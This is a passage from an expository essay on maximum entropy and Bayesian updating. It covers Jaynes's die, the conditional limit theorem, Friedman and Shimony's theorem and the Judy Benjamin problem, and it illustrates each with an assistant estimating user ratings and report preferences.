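which is roughly exp(nH(f)) when n is large. Because the entropy H(f) is multiplied by n in the exponent, even a small difference in entropy makes an enormous difference to the count. The maximum entropy distribution for the die has entropy 1.614, and the order-2 Rényi answer has 1.595. In 1,000 tosses, sequences with the maximum entropy frequencies outnumber those with the Rényi frequencies by tens of millions to one.

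Jaynes's concentration theorem, as Grünwald (2008) states it in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, makes this precise. Among all sequences of n tosses that average 4.5, the fraction whose frequencies differ from the maximum entropy probabilities by more than a fixed margin, however small, shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, objected that the theorem supports the rule only if all sequences are equally probable. Otherwise, a majority of the sequences need not have most of the probability. For example, if the die can only roll a 4 or a 5, nearly all the sequences in the count are impossible.

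If all 6ⁿ sequences are equally probable, however long the series, then the tosses are independent and each face has probability 1/6. An agent that believes this should still give each face 1/6 on the next toss, even after learning the surprising average. So the assumption that makes the theorem relevant to the tosses already made also makes the maximum entropy answer wrong for the toss Jaynes asked about.

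### The conditional limit theorem

A related result, the conditional limit theorem or Gibbs conditioning principle, drops the assumption that all sequences are equally probable. Grünwald credits its original version to Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover (1981). Suppose n independent draws come from a known distribution P, and someone reports that their average was m. The report is an event, because each sequence either has that average or doesn't, so an agent can condition on it. The theorem describes what happens to the probabilities for one of the n draws:

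1. Before the report, the probability that the draws have frequencies f is the number of sequences with those frequencies times the probability of each such sequence. For large n this is roughly exp(−nD(f‖P)).
2. The report rules out all frequencies that do not average m. Conditioning leaves the rest in proportion.
3. Let f* be the remaining possibility with the least relative entropy from P. Any other possibility f is less probable than f* by a factor of about exp(−n[D(f‖P) − D(f*‖P)]), which falls towards zero as n grows. Nearly all the probability ends up close to f*.
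4. The report treats the draws alike, so the probability that a particular draw was a 6 equals the expected frequency of 6s. It therefore approaches the value that f* gives.

For a fair die, we can calculate the convergence exactly. If two tosses average 4.5, they add up to 9, so they must be (3, 6), (4, 5), (5, 4) or (6, 3). Four tosses with the same average add up to 18, which can happen in 80 ways, 25 of which begin with a 6.

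| Probability that the first toss was: | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tosses averaging 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 tosses | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 tosses | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Grünwald proves a stronger version, in which a growing block of draws behaves like independent draws from the minimum relative entropy distribution, as long as the block becomes a negligible share of the sample.

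Here the entropy rule follows from Bayes's theorem, so it needs no separate justification. Shalizi's *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) describes it "as a short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances".

### The next toss

Those circumstances do not include the next toss. Porta Mana (2009) points out in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* that the most rigorous proofs cover only tosses that contributed to the average. If the die is known to be fair, the average changes the probabilities for those tosses but not for any others.

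For the assistant, this is the difference between guessing what a surveyed user said and predicting what a new user will say. Suppose it already knows exactly how ratings are distributed among all users, and the average rating in a survey of some of them is unusually high. It should raise its estimate of what each surveyed user said, but it should not change its prediction for someone outside the survey.

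In practice the assistant won't know the distribution and will learn something about it from the survey. It therefore needs a prior over the possible distributions, which it can update on the reported average using Bayes's theorem. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, derives the exact formula for the next toss this way. After a very large number of tosses, only distributions with an expected value close to 4.5 still have appreciable probability. The reported average doesn't distinguish further among these, so their relative probabilities depend on the prior.

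The table gives the answer for several priors, as the number of tosses grows without limit.

| What the AI assumed about the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Multinomial prior | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| All distributions equally probable | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |
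| Dirichlet prior favouring fairness | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.140 | 0.206 | 0.392 |
| Only 1s and 6s ever occur | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |

The multinomial prior gives a distribution q a weight of roughly exp(LH(q)), where H(q) is the entropy of q and L is a large number, so it strongly favours distributions with high entropy. The prior reproduces the maximum entropy answer if the number of tosses is much larger than L. If L is much larger than the number of tosses, the prior outweighs the report and the prediction stays close to uniform.

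The Dirichlet prior in the table gives q a weight proportional to (q₁q₂…q₆) raised to a power that is large but much smaller than the number of tosses. This prior also favours even distributions, but Porta Mana found that it leads to the distribution that maximises a different quantity, the Burg entropy, defined as the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities.

For a die, the middle three rows are close enough that the choice might not matter much, but it matters more for ratings. If the assistant has good reason to think that people either love or hate features of this kind, the chance that the next user rates the feature 1 is nearer 30% than 5%, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to make it compulsory.

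### Small samples

The maximum entropy calculation ignores the number of tosses, so it can give absurd results. Suppose only one user has rated the feature, with a 6. If the assistant takes 6 as the expected value, it must be certain that the next user will also give a 6. If it had instead started by treating all distributions as equally probable, it would assign that rating a probability of 2/7, or about 0.29.

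Porta Mana compared the maximum entropy rule with several explicit priors for 1, 2, 6 and 12 tosses and for very large numbers of tosses. If two tosses average 5, neither can have been a 1, yet the rule gives 1 a positive probability. A single toss cannot average 3.5, but given that average the rule still produces a uniform distribution, with no sign of the error. Even for 12 tosses averaging 5, Porta Mana thought the rule put too much probability on 5 and 6 for a new toss, but acknowledges that this last judgment depends on how strongly one expects dice to be fair.

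### Turning data into a constraint

"The tosses averaged 4.5" describes past tosses, but maximising entropy requires a constraint on the agent's probabilities, such as "the expected value of the next toss is 4.5". In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) argues that getting from one to the other requires a separate "constraint rule". The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory and shows that other rules can lead to very different probabilities.

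*The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, an informal defence of the maximum entropy rule, describes a factory manager who knows the average number of orders for red, yellow and green widgets on past days and adopts these averages as expected values for today. That step is easy to miss. A reader asked why the manager shouldn't put a prior on sequences of orders and condition on the averages directly.

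Caticha, who defends entropy methods, agrees that sample averages are not expected values and that confusing them can cause errors in small samples. The proposed remedy uses entropy only to choose the form of the distribution, with probabilities proportional to exp(λi), and leaves λ unknown. The agent then gives λ a prior p(λ) and updates it on the tosses by Bayes's theorem. At the most probable value of λ,

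expected value = observed average + (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ.

Suppose the assistant has 10 ratings averaging 4.5, and its prior for λ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so it expects ratings to be fairly even. The correction is then −2.5λ. Solving gives a λ of about 0.187 and an expected rating of 4.03. The probability of a 6 falls from 0.347 to 0.253, and the probability of a 1 rises from 0.054 to 0.099. With 1,000 ratings, the expected rating would be 4.49, and the two constraint rules would nearly agree.

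This remedy requires the assistant to know that the average captures the relevant information. Someone with the individual ratings could also average their squares or cubes, and Caticha holds that data alone give no reason to constrain one of these averages rather than another. Porta Mana shows how strong the assumption is. If only the average matters for prediction, other facts about the same sample are irrelevant, so the assistant would have to leave its prediction for the next user unchanged even after learning that 30% of the surveyed users gave the feature a 1. It would do better to drop the assumption, and better still to ask for the individual ratings at the start.

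The choice of constraint rule also bears on whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning, the subject of Friedman and Shimony's theorem, and Uffink considers it crucial to that debate.

A colleague might avoid the conversion by telling the assistant, "Your expected rating for the next user should be 4.5," which is already a constraint. Bickel (2015), in *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict, expert opinion*, uses the conditional limit theorem to justify minimum relative entropy in such cases, including when experts persuade an agent that its probabilities should lie within a certain set. The agent imagines drawing a huge sample from its current distribution and conditions on the sample's frequencies falling within the set. As the imaginary sample grows, the resulting distribution approaches the minimum relative entropy distribution.

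An advantage of Bickel's method is that it needs no real sample. But the assistant has received a message from a colleague, and the method conditions instead on a fact about draws that nobody made. The calculation leaves out how likely the colleague was to send that message if the next user loved the feature, or hated it.

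## The three-sided die: Friedman and Shimony's theorem

When a colleague tells the assistant what score to expect from the next user, the maximum entropy rule produces a definite distribution without using the probability of that message. The assistant might get the same distribution by conditioning, if it gave "the expected score is r" a prior probability for each r and then conditioned on the one it heard. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony (1971) examined this possibility in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* and found that the two methods agree only if the assistant was certain in advance that the message would leave its expected score unchanged.

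A three-sided die is enough to show the problem. Its faces stand for satisfaction scores, where 1 means dissatisfied, 2 neutral and 3 satisfied. The assistant has no reason to favour any score, so it gives each a probability of 1/3, which makes its expected score 2.

### Why "neutral" can only become less likely

As with Jaynes's die, each step up the scale multiplies the probability by the same factor x. If the colleague reports an expected score of 2.5, x is about 2.303. A report of 1.5 gives the same probabilities in reverse order.

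| Reported expected score | Dissatisfied | Neutral | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

The three probabilities are in the ratio 1/x : 1 : x, so neutral has probability 1/(1/x + 1 + x). The sum x + 1/x reaches its minimum of 2 only at x = 1, which corresponds to a report of 2. Neutral therefore has probability 1/3 when the report is 2 and less than 1/3 for any other report.

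Now consider the assistant before the message arrives. If it is going to condition on whichever report it receives, the law of total probability requires

P(neutral) = Σ P(report r) P(neutral | report r), with the sum over all possible reports.

Suppose the AI thinks reports of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are equally likely. Its probability for neutral after each report would be 0.268, 0.333 and 0.268, which average 0.290, but its prior was 0.333. If it thinks every value between 1 and 3 is equally likely, the average is 0.236. The updated probability reaches 1/3 only after a report of 2 and is lower after any other report, so the average can equal the prior only if the AI is certain the report will be 2.

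### The theorem and its proof

Friedman and Shimony were writing about statistical mechanics, where the possibilities are the energy states of a physical system. In general terms, they considered n possibilities with values E₁, …, Eₙ and made four assumptions:

1. Without further evidence, each possibility has probability 1/n.
2. For each r there is a proposition d_r, which fixes the expected value at r. Exactly one of these is true, and the agent has prior probabilities for them.
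3. Conditioning on d_r gives the maximum entropy distribution with expected value r.
4. One of the n values equals their ordinary average, Ē.

It follows that the proposition fixing the expected value at Ē has prior probability 1.

The proof is similar to the one for the neutral score. The possibility whose value is Ē has posterior probability 1/Σ exp(λ(Eⱼ − Ē)), where λ is the multiplier that produces the expected value r. Since exp(u) is at least 1 + u, and the differences Eⱼ − Ē sum to zero, the denominator is at least n. If the values are not all the same, it equals n only when λ = 0, which means r = Ē. The posterior therefore never exceeds the prior of 1/n. By the law of total probability, the posterior must average to the prior over the possible values of r, so the AI must have been certain in advance that r would equal Ē.

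The fourth assumption fails for an ordinary die, since no face has 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, replaced it with the condition that there are at least three possibilities, all with different values. Let g(E) be the average of exp(λE)/Σ exp(λEⱼ) over the possible values of λ, weighted by the prior probability of the corresponding evidence. The first three assumptions require g to equal 1/n at each of E₁, …, Eₙ. But unless all the weight is on λ = 0, the slope of g increases with E, so g can equal 1/n at no more than two values of E. Since there are at least three, all the weight must be on λ = 0, and the expected value must be Ē.

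For the six-sided die, faces 3 and 4 together correspond to the neutral score. Their combined probability starts at 1/3 and falls to 0.280 after updating on Jaynes's report of an average of 4.5. Yu notes that Seidenfeld stressed the same difficulty for minimum relative entropy, the rule used when the priors are unequal.

The theorem does not hold when there are only two possibilities. If users can give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the colleague says to expect 70% thumbs up, that determines both probabilities without any appeal to entropy. The assistant could have thought reports of 30% and 70% equally likely beforehand, and its posteriors would average to the prior of 1/2. The problem arises when several distributions satisfy the constraint and the rule is needed to select one.

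### The first replies

In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni (1972) saw no inconsistency. On a three-point scale, "the expected score is 2" and "I have no reason to favour any score" both lead to the uniform distribution. They concluded that the two statements mean the same thing.

Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that the statements are equivalent only to someone who already accepts the maximum entropy rule, which was the point in dispute. A colleague who has studied the users and found an expected score of 2 has positive information about them that an assistant with no reason to favour any score lacks. The objection was that evidence of this kind can lower the probability of the middle value but never raise it, and it did not depend on two statements leading to the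 same distribution. If an agent knows that one of its probabilities cannot rise, and thinks it might fall, that probability is already too high.

According to Friedman, Gage and Hestenes also replied that the uniform prior implies an expected value, the ordinary average, and so the probability of that expected value is 1. Friedman agreed about the average but not that its probability is 1. An assistant with a uniform prior has an expected score of 2, but it can still doubt that the colleague, who knows more, will report 2. Friedman argued that if it could not, it is hard to see how a Bayesian could let evidence change an expected value at all.

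Their other point was about how to define the evidence. Friedman and Shimony had described it as evidence that the posterior expected value is r, but Gage and Hestenes thought Jaynes's method required the plain proposition that the expected value is r. Friedman thought this exposed a new difficulty, because no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. The colleague might more reasonably say that the expected score lies between two limits.

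The problem remains if the report gives an interval instead of an exact value. If the interval includes 2, the maximum entropy answer is uniform. Otherwise it is the same as the answer for the endpoint closer to 2, so "between 2.3 and 2.5" gives 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495, exactly as "2.3" would. The probability of neutral still never rises above 1/3. The assistant could avoid the inconsistency only by being certain that every interval it might hear would include 2, but then no report would ever change its probabilities.

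### Could certainty about the average be reasonable?

The physicist Arthur Hobson (1972) accepted that the expected value has probability 1 and argued that this is harmless. In his view, an inductive prediction can have probability 1 on the available data and still turn out wrong if the data left out something important. Someone who knows only that a die is a cube numbered 1 to 6 should predict a long-run average of 3.5. If the die turns out to have a weight inside, that prediction was still the best available at the time.

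Shimony replied that the die's centre of mass must lie somewhere inside the cube, and if it lies closer to one face, the opposite face comes up more often. To be certain of an average of 3.5, an agent would have to give probability zero to every position that leads to a different average, and those positions make up most of the cube. An agent that is supposed to acknowledge its ignorance has no grounds for this. Likewise, an assistant that has heard nothing about a feature's popularity shouldn't rule out in advance that the feature is popular or that it is unpopular.

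Limit theorems don't supply the missing grounds. The average of many independent tosses of a fair die is almost certain to be close to 3.5, but Friedman pointed out that the tosses are not independent for someone who doesn't know whether the die is fair. If the first thousand results are mostly 5s and 6s, later results are likely to be too. Shimony added that background information that contains nothing about a link between tosses is not evidence that there is no link.

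Yu has recently defended a position close to Hobson's. In 1985 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that an agent enlarge its space of possibilities to very long sequences of tosses, treat all sequences as equally probable, and condition on their average. As the sequences grow, the result approaches the maximum entropy distribution. Nearly all long sequences average close to 3.5, so the prior is degenerate, as the theorem requires. Yu argues that probability 1 in an infinite space need not mean absolute certainty, and that the agent can still learn from a surprising average.

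This defence works where the agent knows how the draws arise. In the conditional limit theorem, the die is known to be fair, so the agent should be almost certain that a long series will average close to 3.5. If the average is far from 3.5, the agent's update concerns the tosses in that series, and Friedman and Shimony's theorem is no objection to it. The defence is much weaker for an assistant that has never been told the distribution of scores. The defence also requires infinitely many possible averages. If the colleague can send only three messages, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, giving 2.5 a probability of zero rules that message out, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero.

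Yu's second argument is that the problem, if there is one, affects every enlarged space. The prior over scores, the update rule and the probabilities of the possible messages constrain one another, so fixing the first two always limits the third. Yu sees no qualitative difference between a limit that forces all the probability onto one message and a weaker limit.

But the difference matters if the assistant is supposed to learn. Take another enlarged space that Yu discusses, in which the possibilities are the distributions themselves and all of them are equally probable. For the three-point score, conditioning on the expected score gives neutral the following probabilities:

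| Expected score | Maximum entropy | All distributions equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.268 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2.5 | 0.268 | 0.250 |

The distributions with an expected score of 2 range from everyone being neutral to half the users being dissatisfied and half satisfied. If these distributions are equally probable, the average share of neutral users is 1/2. This is higher than the assistant's prior for neutral, which is exactly 1/3, so a score of 2 is evidence for neutral and balances the evidence against it from higher and lower scores. An enlarged space does limit the probabilities of messages, as Yu maintains, but here the assistant can remain uncertain within those limits about what the colleague will report.

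### Two kinds of ignorance

Caticha rejects the assumption that the uniform prior and the average over possible reports describe the same state of knowledge. A uniform distribution is right for an agent that knows nothing about a three-sided die. An agent that knows that the expected value is the relevant quantity, but not what it is, should instead average the maximum entropy distributions over the possible expected values and accept that the middle face then has a probability below 1/3.

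Caticha supports this with a symmetry argument. If we relabel the faces so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, the same averaging lowers the probability of the face originally labelled 1. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to prefer either labelling, so singling out one of the averages already adds information.

On this account, an assistant that thinks all expected scores between 1 and 3 are equally likely should start with probabilities of about 0.382, 0.236 and 0.382. Conditioning on a report of 2.5 then gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, as the maximum entropy rule requires. This removes the inconsistency, and the probability of neutral rises from 0.236 to 0.268.

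For this repair to work, the assistant must remember that its starting probabilities are an average over a family of distributions. If it just takes 0.382, 0.236 and 0.382 as its prior and minimises relative entropy subject to an expected score of 2.5, it gets about 0.152, 0.195 and 0.652, and the theorem for unequal priors applies again. The assistant also needs a reason to think that the expected score captures what matters about the users. A colleague's habit of reporting averages doesn't provide one, since the colleague may just find averages convenient. Caticha's reply therefore defends the rule in cases like thermal equilibrium, where physics singles out the expected energy, but is a weaker defence for satisfaction scores.

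Shimony's later summary, *The status of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1993), is consistent with this account. It describes the critics as trying to find the rule's unstated assumptions and work out when one may legitimately apply it.

### Denying that the constraint has a probability

Jaynes objected that the constraint is not a well-defined proposition that can go into Bayes's theorem. Like the 3 to 1 message about tables, "the expected score is 2.5" is not an event in the space of outcomes. Without a prior probability for the constraint, the weighted average that the proof needs can't be calculated. Friedman and Shimony had themselves raised the option of not assigning the constraint a probability.

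This option is consistent, but it means giving up the idea that maximum entropy is a shortcut for conditioning on the constraint. It is also hard to maintain in practice. Even if "the expected score is 2.5" has no probability, "the colleague will write that the expected score is 2.5" is an ordinary event that does have one. The assistant may know from experience that the colleague's reports are usually high. If it plans to answer every such message with the maximum entropy distribution, the same calculation applies to the messages.

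In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), Seidenfeld ruled out another defense of maximum entropy. The report in Jaynes's die problem is an average of past tosses, which is clearly an event. His Result 3 is that no exchangeable Bayesian model yields the maximum entropy distribution for the next toss when the constraint has this meaning. A model is exchangeable if the probability of a series of results does not depend on their order. This is a natural assumption for tosses of one die, or for ratings from users the assistant knows nothing about individually.

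Suppose the assistant learns one user's score and takes it as the expected score for the next user. After a 1 or a 3, it is certain that the next user will give the same score. After a 2, it considers all three scores equally likely. Since each score had probability 1/3 for the first user, the probability that the second user gives a 2 is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. But exchangeability requires this probability to be 1/3, the same as for the first user.

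Larger samples don't solve this problem. To match the maximum entropy answer for every possible average, the assistant would have to be certain that the sample average will be 2, which means the average would have zero variance. But in an exchangeable model of a series that can continue indefinitely, the scores can't be negatively correlated, so the variance of the average of n scores is at least 2/(3n).

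Result 3 rules out an exact match but not an approximation. The multinomial prior that Porta Mana studied is exchangeable, and it comes close to the maximum entropy answer when the number L in the prior is large and the number of tosses is much larger than L. But the approximation improves only as the assistant's prior approaches the certainty about the average that the theorem requires. For the three-point score with L = 1,000, the assistant's prior for the long-run average has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so an average of 2.5 would be about 19 standard deviations from what it expected.

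### When does an old constraint lapse?

Seidenfeld also described a case in which a constraint comes first and an event second. An agent is told that a six-sided die has an expected value of 3.5, so the maximum entropy rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. It then learns that the die landed on an odd number. Conditioning removes the even faces. The agent could instead look for the most spread-out distribution over 1, 3 and 5 that still has an expected value of 3.5.

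| | 1 | 3 | 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on "odd" | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3 |
| Keeping the constraint | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 | 3.5 |

The constraint made no difference to the original uniform distribution, but it makes a considerable difference if the agent keeps it after learning that the roll was odd. Learning this gives the agent no reason to favour 5 over 1. It does so only because it keeps the expected value at 3.5, which stopped being correct once the even faces were ruled out.

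*Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (2007) defends entropy methods by distinguishing constraints that commute, meaning that the order of processing makes no difference, from constraints that do not. An event and an expected value may not commute, although two observed events do. If the agent learns "odd" first and "expected value 3.5" second, it ends with the lower row of the table. If it learns them in the opposite order and processes each in turn, it ends with the upper row. The paper recommends processing constraints in sequence when new information makes the old constraint obsolete, and together when the old constraint remains valid.

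*Maximum Entropy* (2009) distinguishes sequential from simultaneous updating. In sequential updating, the result of the first update becomes the prior for the second, and the first constraint need no longer hold. In simultaneous updating, the agent returns to its original prior and imposes both constraints on it. Seidenfeld's case calls for the sequential method, which agrees with conditioning, so the case does not show that entropy methods are wrong as long as the user knows which method to apply. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) argues that a general framework must be able to combine expected values with direct observations, and any such combination depends on the choice between sequential and simultaneous updating.

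The choice can drastically change what an AI believes about a person. In the earlier example, a colleague told the assistant to expect a report of three pages on average, and the four possible reports ran to one, two, three and four pages. If the assistant then learns that the reader does not want tables, only the one-page brief report and the three-page thorough report remain. Conditioning gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70, and the expected length falls to 2.4 pages. If the assistant also keeps the colleague's average, it must become certain that she wants the thorough report, since any chance of the one-page report would bring the average below three pages. If it had instead learned that she wants a brief report, no distribution would satisfy both that fact and the average.

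If the colleague didn't know the reader's view of tables when making the estimate, the estimate no longer holds and the assistant should condition on that view. If the colleague already knew that she dislikes tables and still said to expect three pages, the constraint remains valid, and an assistant that trusts the colleague completely should be certain about the thorough report. The message is worded the same in both cases, so the assistant has to find out what the colleague knew when writing it.

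## A conditional statement: the Judy Benjamin problem

In the first message, the colleague said that if the reader wants the thorough report, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of tables, but did not say how likely the reader is to want that report. Van Fraassen's story of Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier, poses the same problem.

Van Fraassen took the heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's Blue Army patrol gets lost during war games. The terrain has a Blue half and a Red half, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy has no idea where she is, so she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She reaches her own headquarters by radio. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but tells her that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. Then the radio fails. What probability should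 she now give to being in Blue territory?

| Judy's location | What the reader wants | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Red Headquarters | Thorough, tables | 1/4 |
| Red Second Company | Thorough, no tables | 1/4 |
| Blue, both areas together | Brief, with or without tables | 1/2 |

### Why brief becomes more probable

Let r be the old probability of a thorough report and t the new one. The same division of relative entropy that produced Jeffrey's rule gives

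D(Q‖P) = t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r)) + tD,

where D is the relative entropy between the new and old splits within thorough. The message moves that split from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4), so D = 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5, or about 0.131. The split within brief stays as it was and adds nothing.

The first two terms are smallest when t = r, which would leave the probability of a thorough report alone. But the third term is a charge for changing the split, and it grows with t. Lowering t slightly therefore reduces the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

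t/(1 − t) = exp(−D) × r/(1 − r).

So the assistant multiplies the probability of a thorough report by exp(−D), about 0.877, and rescales. The probability of a thorough report falls from 0.5 to 0.467, and that of a brief report rises to 0.533. The assistant now gives 0.351 to a thorough report with tables, 0.117 to a thorough report without tables, and 0.266 to each kind of brief report.

More lopsided odds make D larger and push brief up further.

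| Odds of tables, if thorough | D | Probability of brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.057 | 0.514 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.131 | 0.533 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.316 | 0.578 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.495 | 0.621 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Certainty | 0.693 | 0.667 |

Odds of 3 to 1 against tables also give 0.533. D is positive unless the message repeats the odds the assistant already held, so the probability of brief can rise but never fall. Critics have called the rule incoherent for this reason. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be engaging in wishful thinking, because she grew more confident that she was among friends as the news about enemy territory got worse.

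### One half or two thirds

Most people think the message shouldn't change the probability of Blue. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) reports that van Fraassen put the problem to many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered 1/2. The officer said where Judy would be if she were in Red territory, which seems to have no bearing on whether she is there. On this view, the assistant should give a probability of 3/8 to a thorough report with tables, 1/8 to a thorough report without them, and 1/4 to each kind of brief report.

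P. M. Williams pointed out a difficulty with this answer, which van Fraassen added to the article in a last-minute footnote. As the odds grow, Judy approaches certainty that she isn't in the Red Second Company area. Her not being there is an ordinary event, so she can condition on it. That leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so Blue gets 2/3. The relative entropy answer approaches the same value. Van Fraassen began to think that the feature he had mocked might help to justify the rule, provided the answer should vary continuously with the odds.

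This later became the first of several principles that van Fraassen and two co-authors laid down for any update rule. If the conditional probability is 1, the agent should condition on "Red Headquarters or Blue", and if it is 0, on "Red Second Company or Blue". If an agent accepts this principle and keeps the intuitive answer, its probability for Blue stays at 1/2 even when the odds are a million to one, then jumps to 2/3 when the conditional probability is 1. Van Fraassen concluded that the intuitive rule was flawed.

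The principle fixes the answer only at the two extremes, 1/2 at even odds and 2/3 at certainty. Many continuous curves connect those points, and they can take quite different values at 3 to 1. The principle also assumes that the assistant learns exactly the same thing from "if she wants the thorough version, she certainly wants tables" as from "she doesn't want a thorough version without tables". Grove and Halpern reject that assumption and get 1/2 for all odds by conditioning on a report of what headquarters believes.

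### Other measures of distance

*A problem for relative information minimizers, continued* (van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman, 1986) drops the demand that the probability of Blue stay at 1/2, but finds a second problem for relative entropy. It describes two other measures of the distance between distributions that agree with Jeffrey's rule and seem just as cautious, but each gives Judy a different answer.

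Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, showed that there are infinitely many such measures. An f-divergence has the form

Σ P(h) f( Q(h)/P(h) ),

where f is a convex function and f(1) = 0. Relative entropy comes from f(x) = x ln x, and every f-divergence they consider reproduces Jeffrey's rule. Their general formula gives these results for the assistant:

| Measure | f(x) | Brief, 3 to 1 | Thorough with tables, 3 to 1 | Brief, 99 to 1 |
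|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | −ln x | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Hellinger | (1 − √x)² | 0.517 | 0.362 | 0.625 |
| Relative entropy | x ln x | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.654 |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.662 |

The Hellinger and chi-squared measures rank distributions in the same order as two members of the Rényi family that Uffink found compatible with the reasonable part of the Shore–Johnson axioms. Under both, as under relative entropy, the probability of brief approaches 2/3 as the odds approach certainty. So neither van Fraassen's first principle nor agreement with Jeffrey's rule distinguishes between these three measures.

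At 3 to 1 the differences are small, though they would matter to an assistant choosing between drafts on a narrow margin. The larger disagreement is about whether the message should change the probability of brief at all, and in which direction.

### Keeping the condition's probability fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the intuitive answer and derive it from Jeffrey's rule. They divide the possibilities into Blue, Red Headquarters and Red Second Company, and keep Blue at its old probability of 1/2, which the officer's message didn't specify. The officer's odds then set Red Headquarters at 3/8 and Red Second Company at 1/8, which gives Jeffrey's rule the probabilities it needs.

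The same update can also be described as what the philosopher Richard Bradley called Adams conditioning. The agent changes the probability of the consequent given the antecedent, and leaves unchanged the probability of the antecedent and all other probabilities conditional on the cells. For the assistant, the antecedent is "she wants the thorough version" and the consequent is "she wants tables". The new probability of each thorough hypothesis is its old probability times its new share of the total for thorough, divided by its old share, so thorough with tables gets 1/4 × 0.75/0.5 = 3/8.

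Douven and Romeijn answer Williams's argument with a case about two sisters. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel with a view, indoors if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will take over the inside room if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Sarah should now rule out the possibility that it rains and they have drinks there. But if she conditioned on "either it won't rain or we won't have drinks", she would also lower her probability of rain, because she would eliminate one of the possibilities in which it rains. The wedding booking gives her no reason to think rain is less likely. Douven and Romeijn conclude that even learning a conditional with certainty can leave its antecedent's probability unchanged, which undercuts van Fraassen's first principle.

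Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah learns more than the bare conditional. She also learns that something will keep them from drinking inside, which she considers independent of the weather. Conditioning on this already rules out drinks in the rain, so the conditional adds nothing and the probability of rain doesn't change. Eva and colleagues thus defend conditioning, but they also concede much of what Douven and Romeijn wanted, because Sarah has to consider why Marian spoke in order to update correctly.

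McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, raises a harder objection: two ways of reporting the same fact lead to different answers. Suppose the colleague is certain that the reader doesn't want a thorough report without tables, and might write either of these messages:

- "If she wants the thorough version, she certainly wants tables." Holding the antecedent fixed leaves brief at 1/2, and thorough with tables rises to 1/2.
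- "If she doesn't want a thorough version with tables, she certainly wants a brief one." Holding this antecedent fixed leaves thorough with tables at 1/4, and brief rises to 3/4.

If the colleague would send either message in exactly the same circumstances, the assistant should end up with the same beliefs whichever one it receives. Douven and Romeijn can answer that the antecedent's probability stays fixed only where the message is irrelevant to the antecedent, and that this can't be true for both wordings. But then the wording alone doesn't justify 1/2, and the assistant needs some information about the colleague's reasons.

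### Scoring the new beliefs by the old ones

Douven and Romeijn also found a distance measure that produces Adams conditioning. It is relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged, D(P‖Q), or inverse relative entropy. Splitting it in the same way as before shows why it leaves the antecedent alone:

D(P‖Q) = r ln(r/t) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − t)) + rD′,

where D′ is the inverse relative entropy between the two splits within thorough. The charge for changing the split now carries the old probability r, which the assistant can't alter. It has nothing to gain by moving t away from r.

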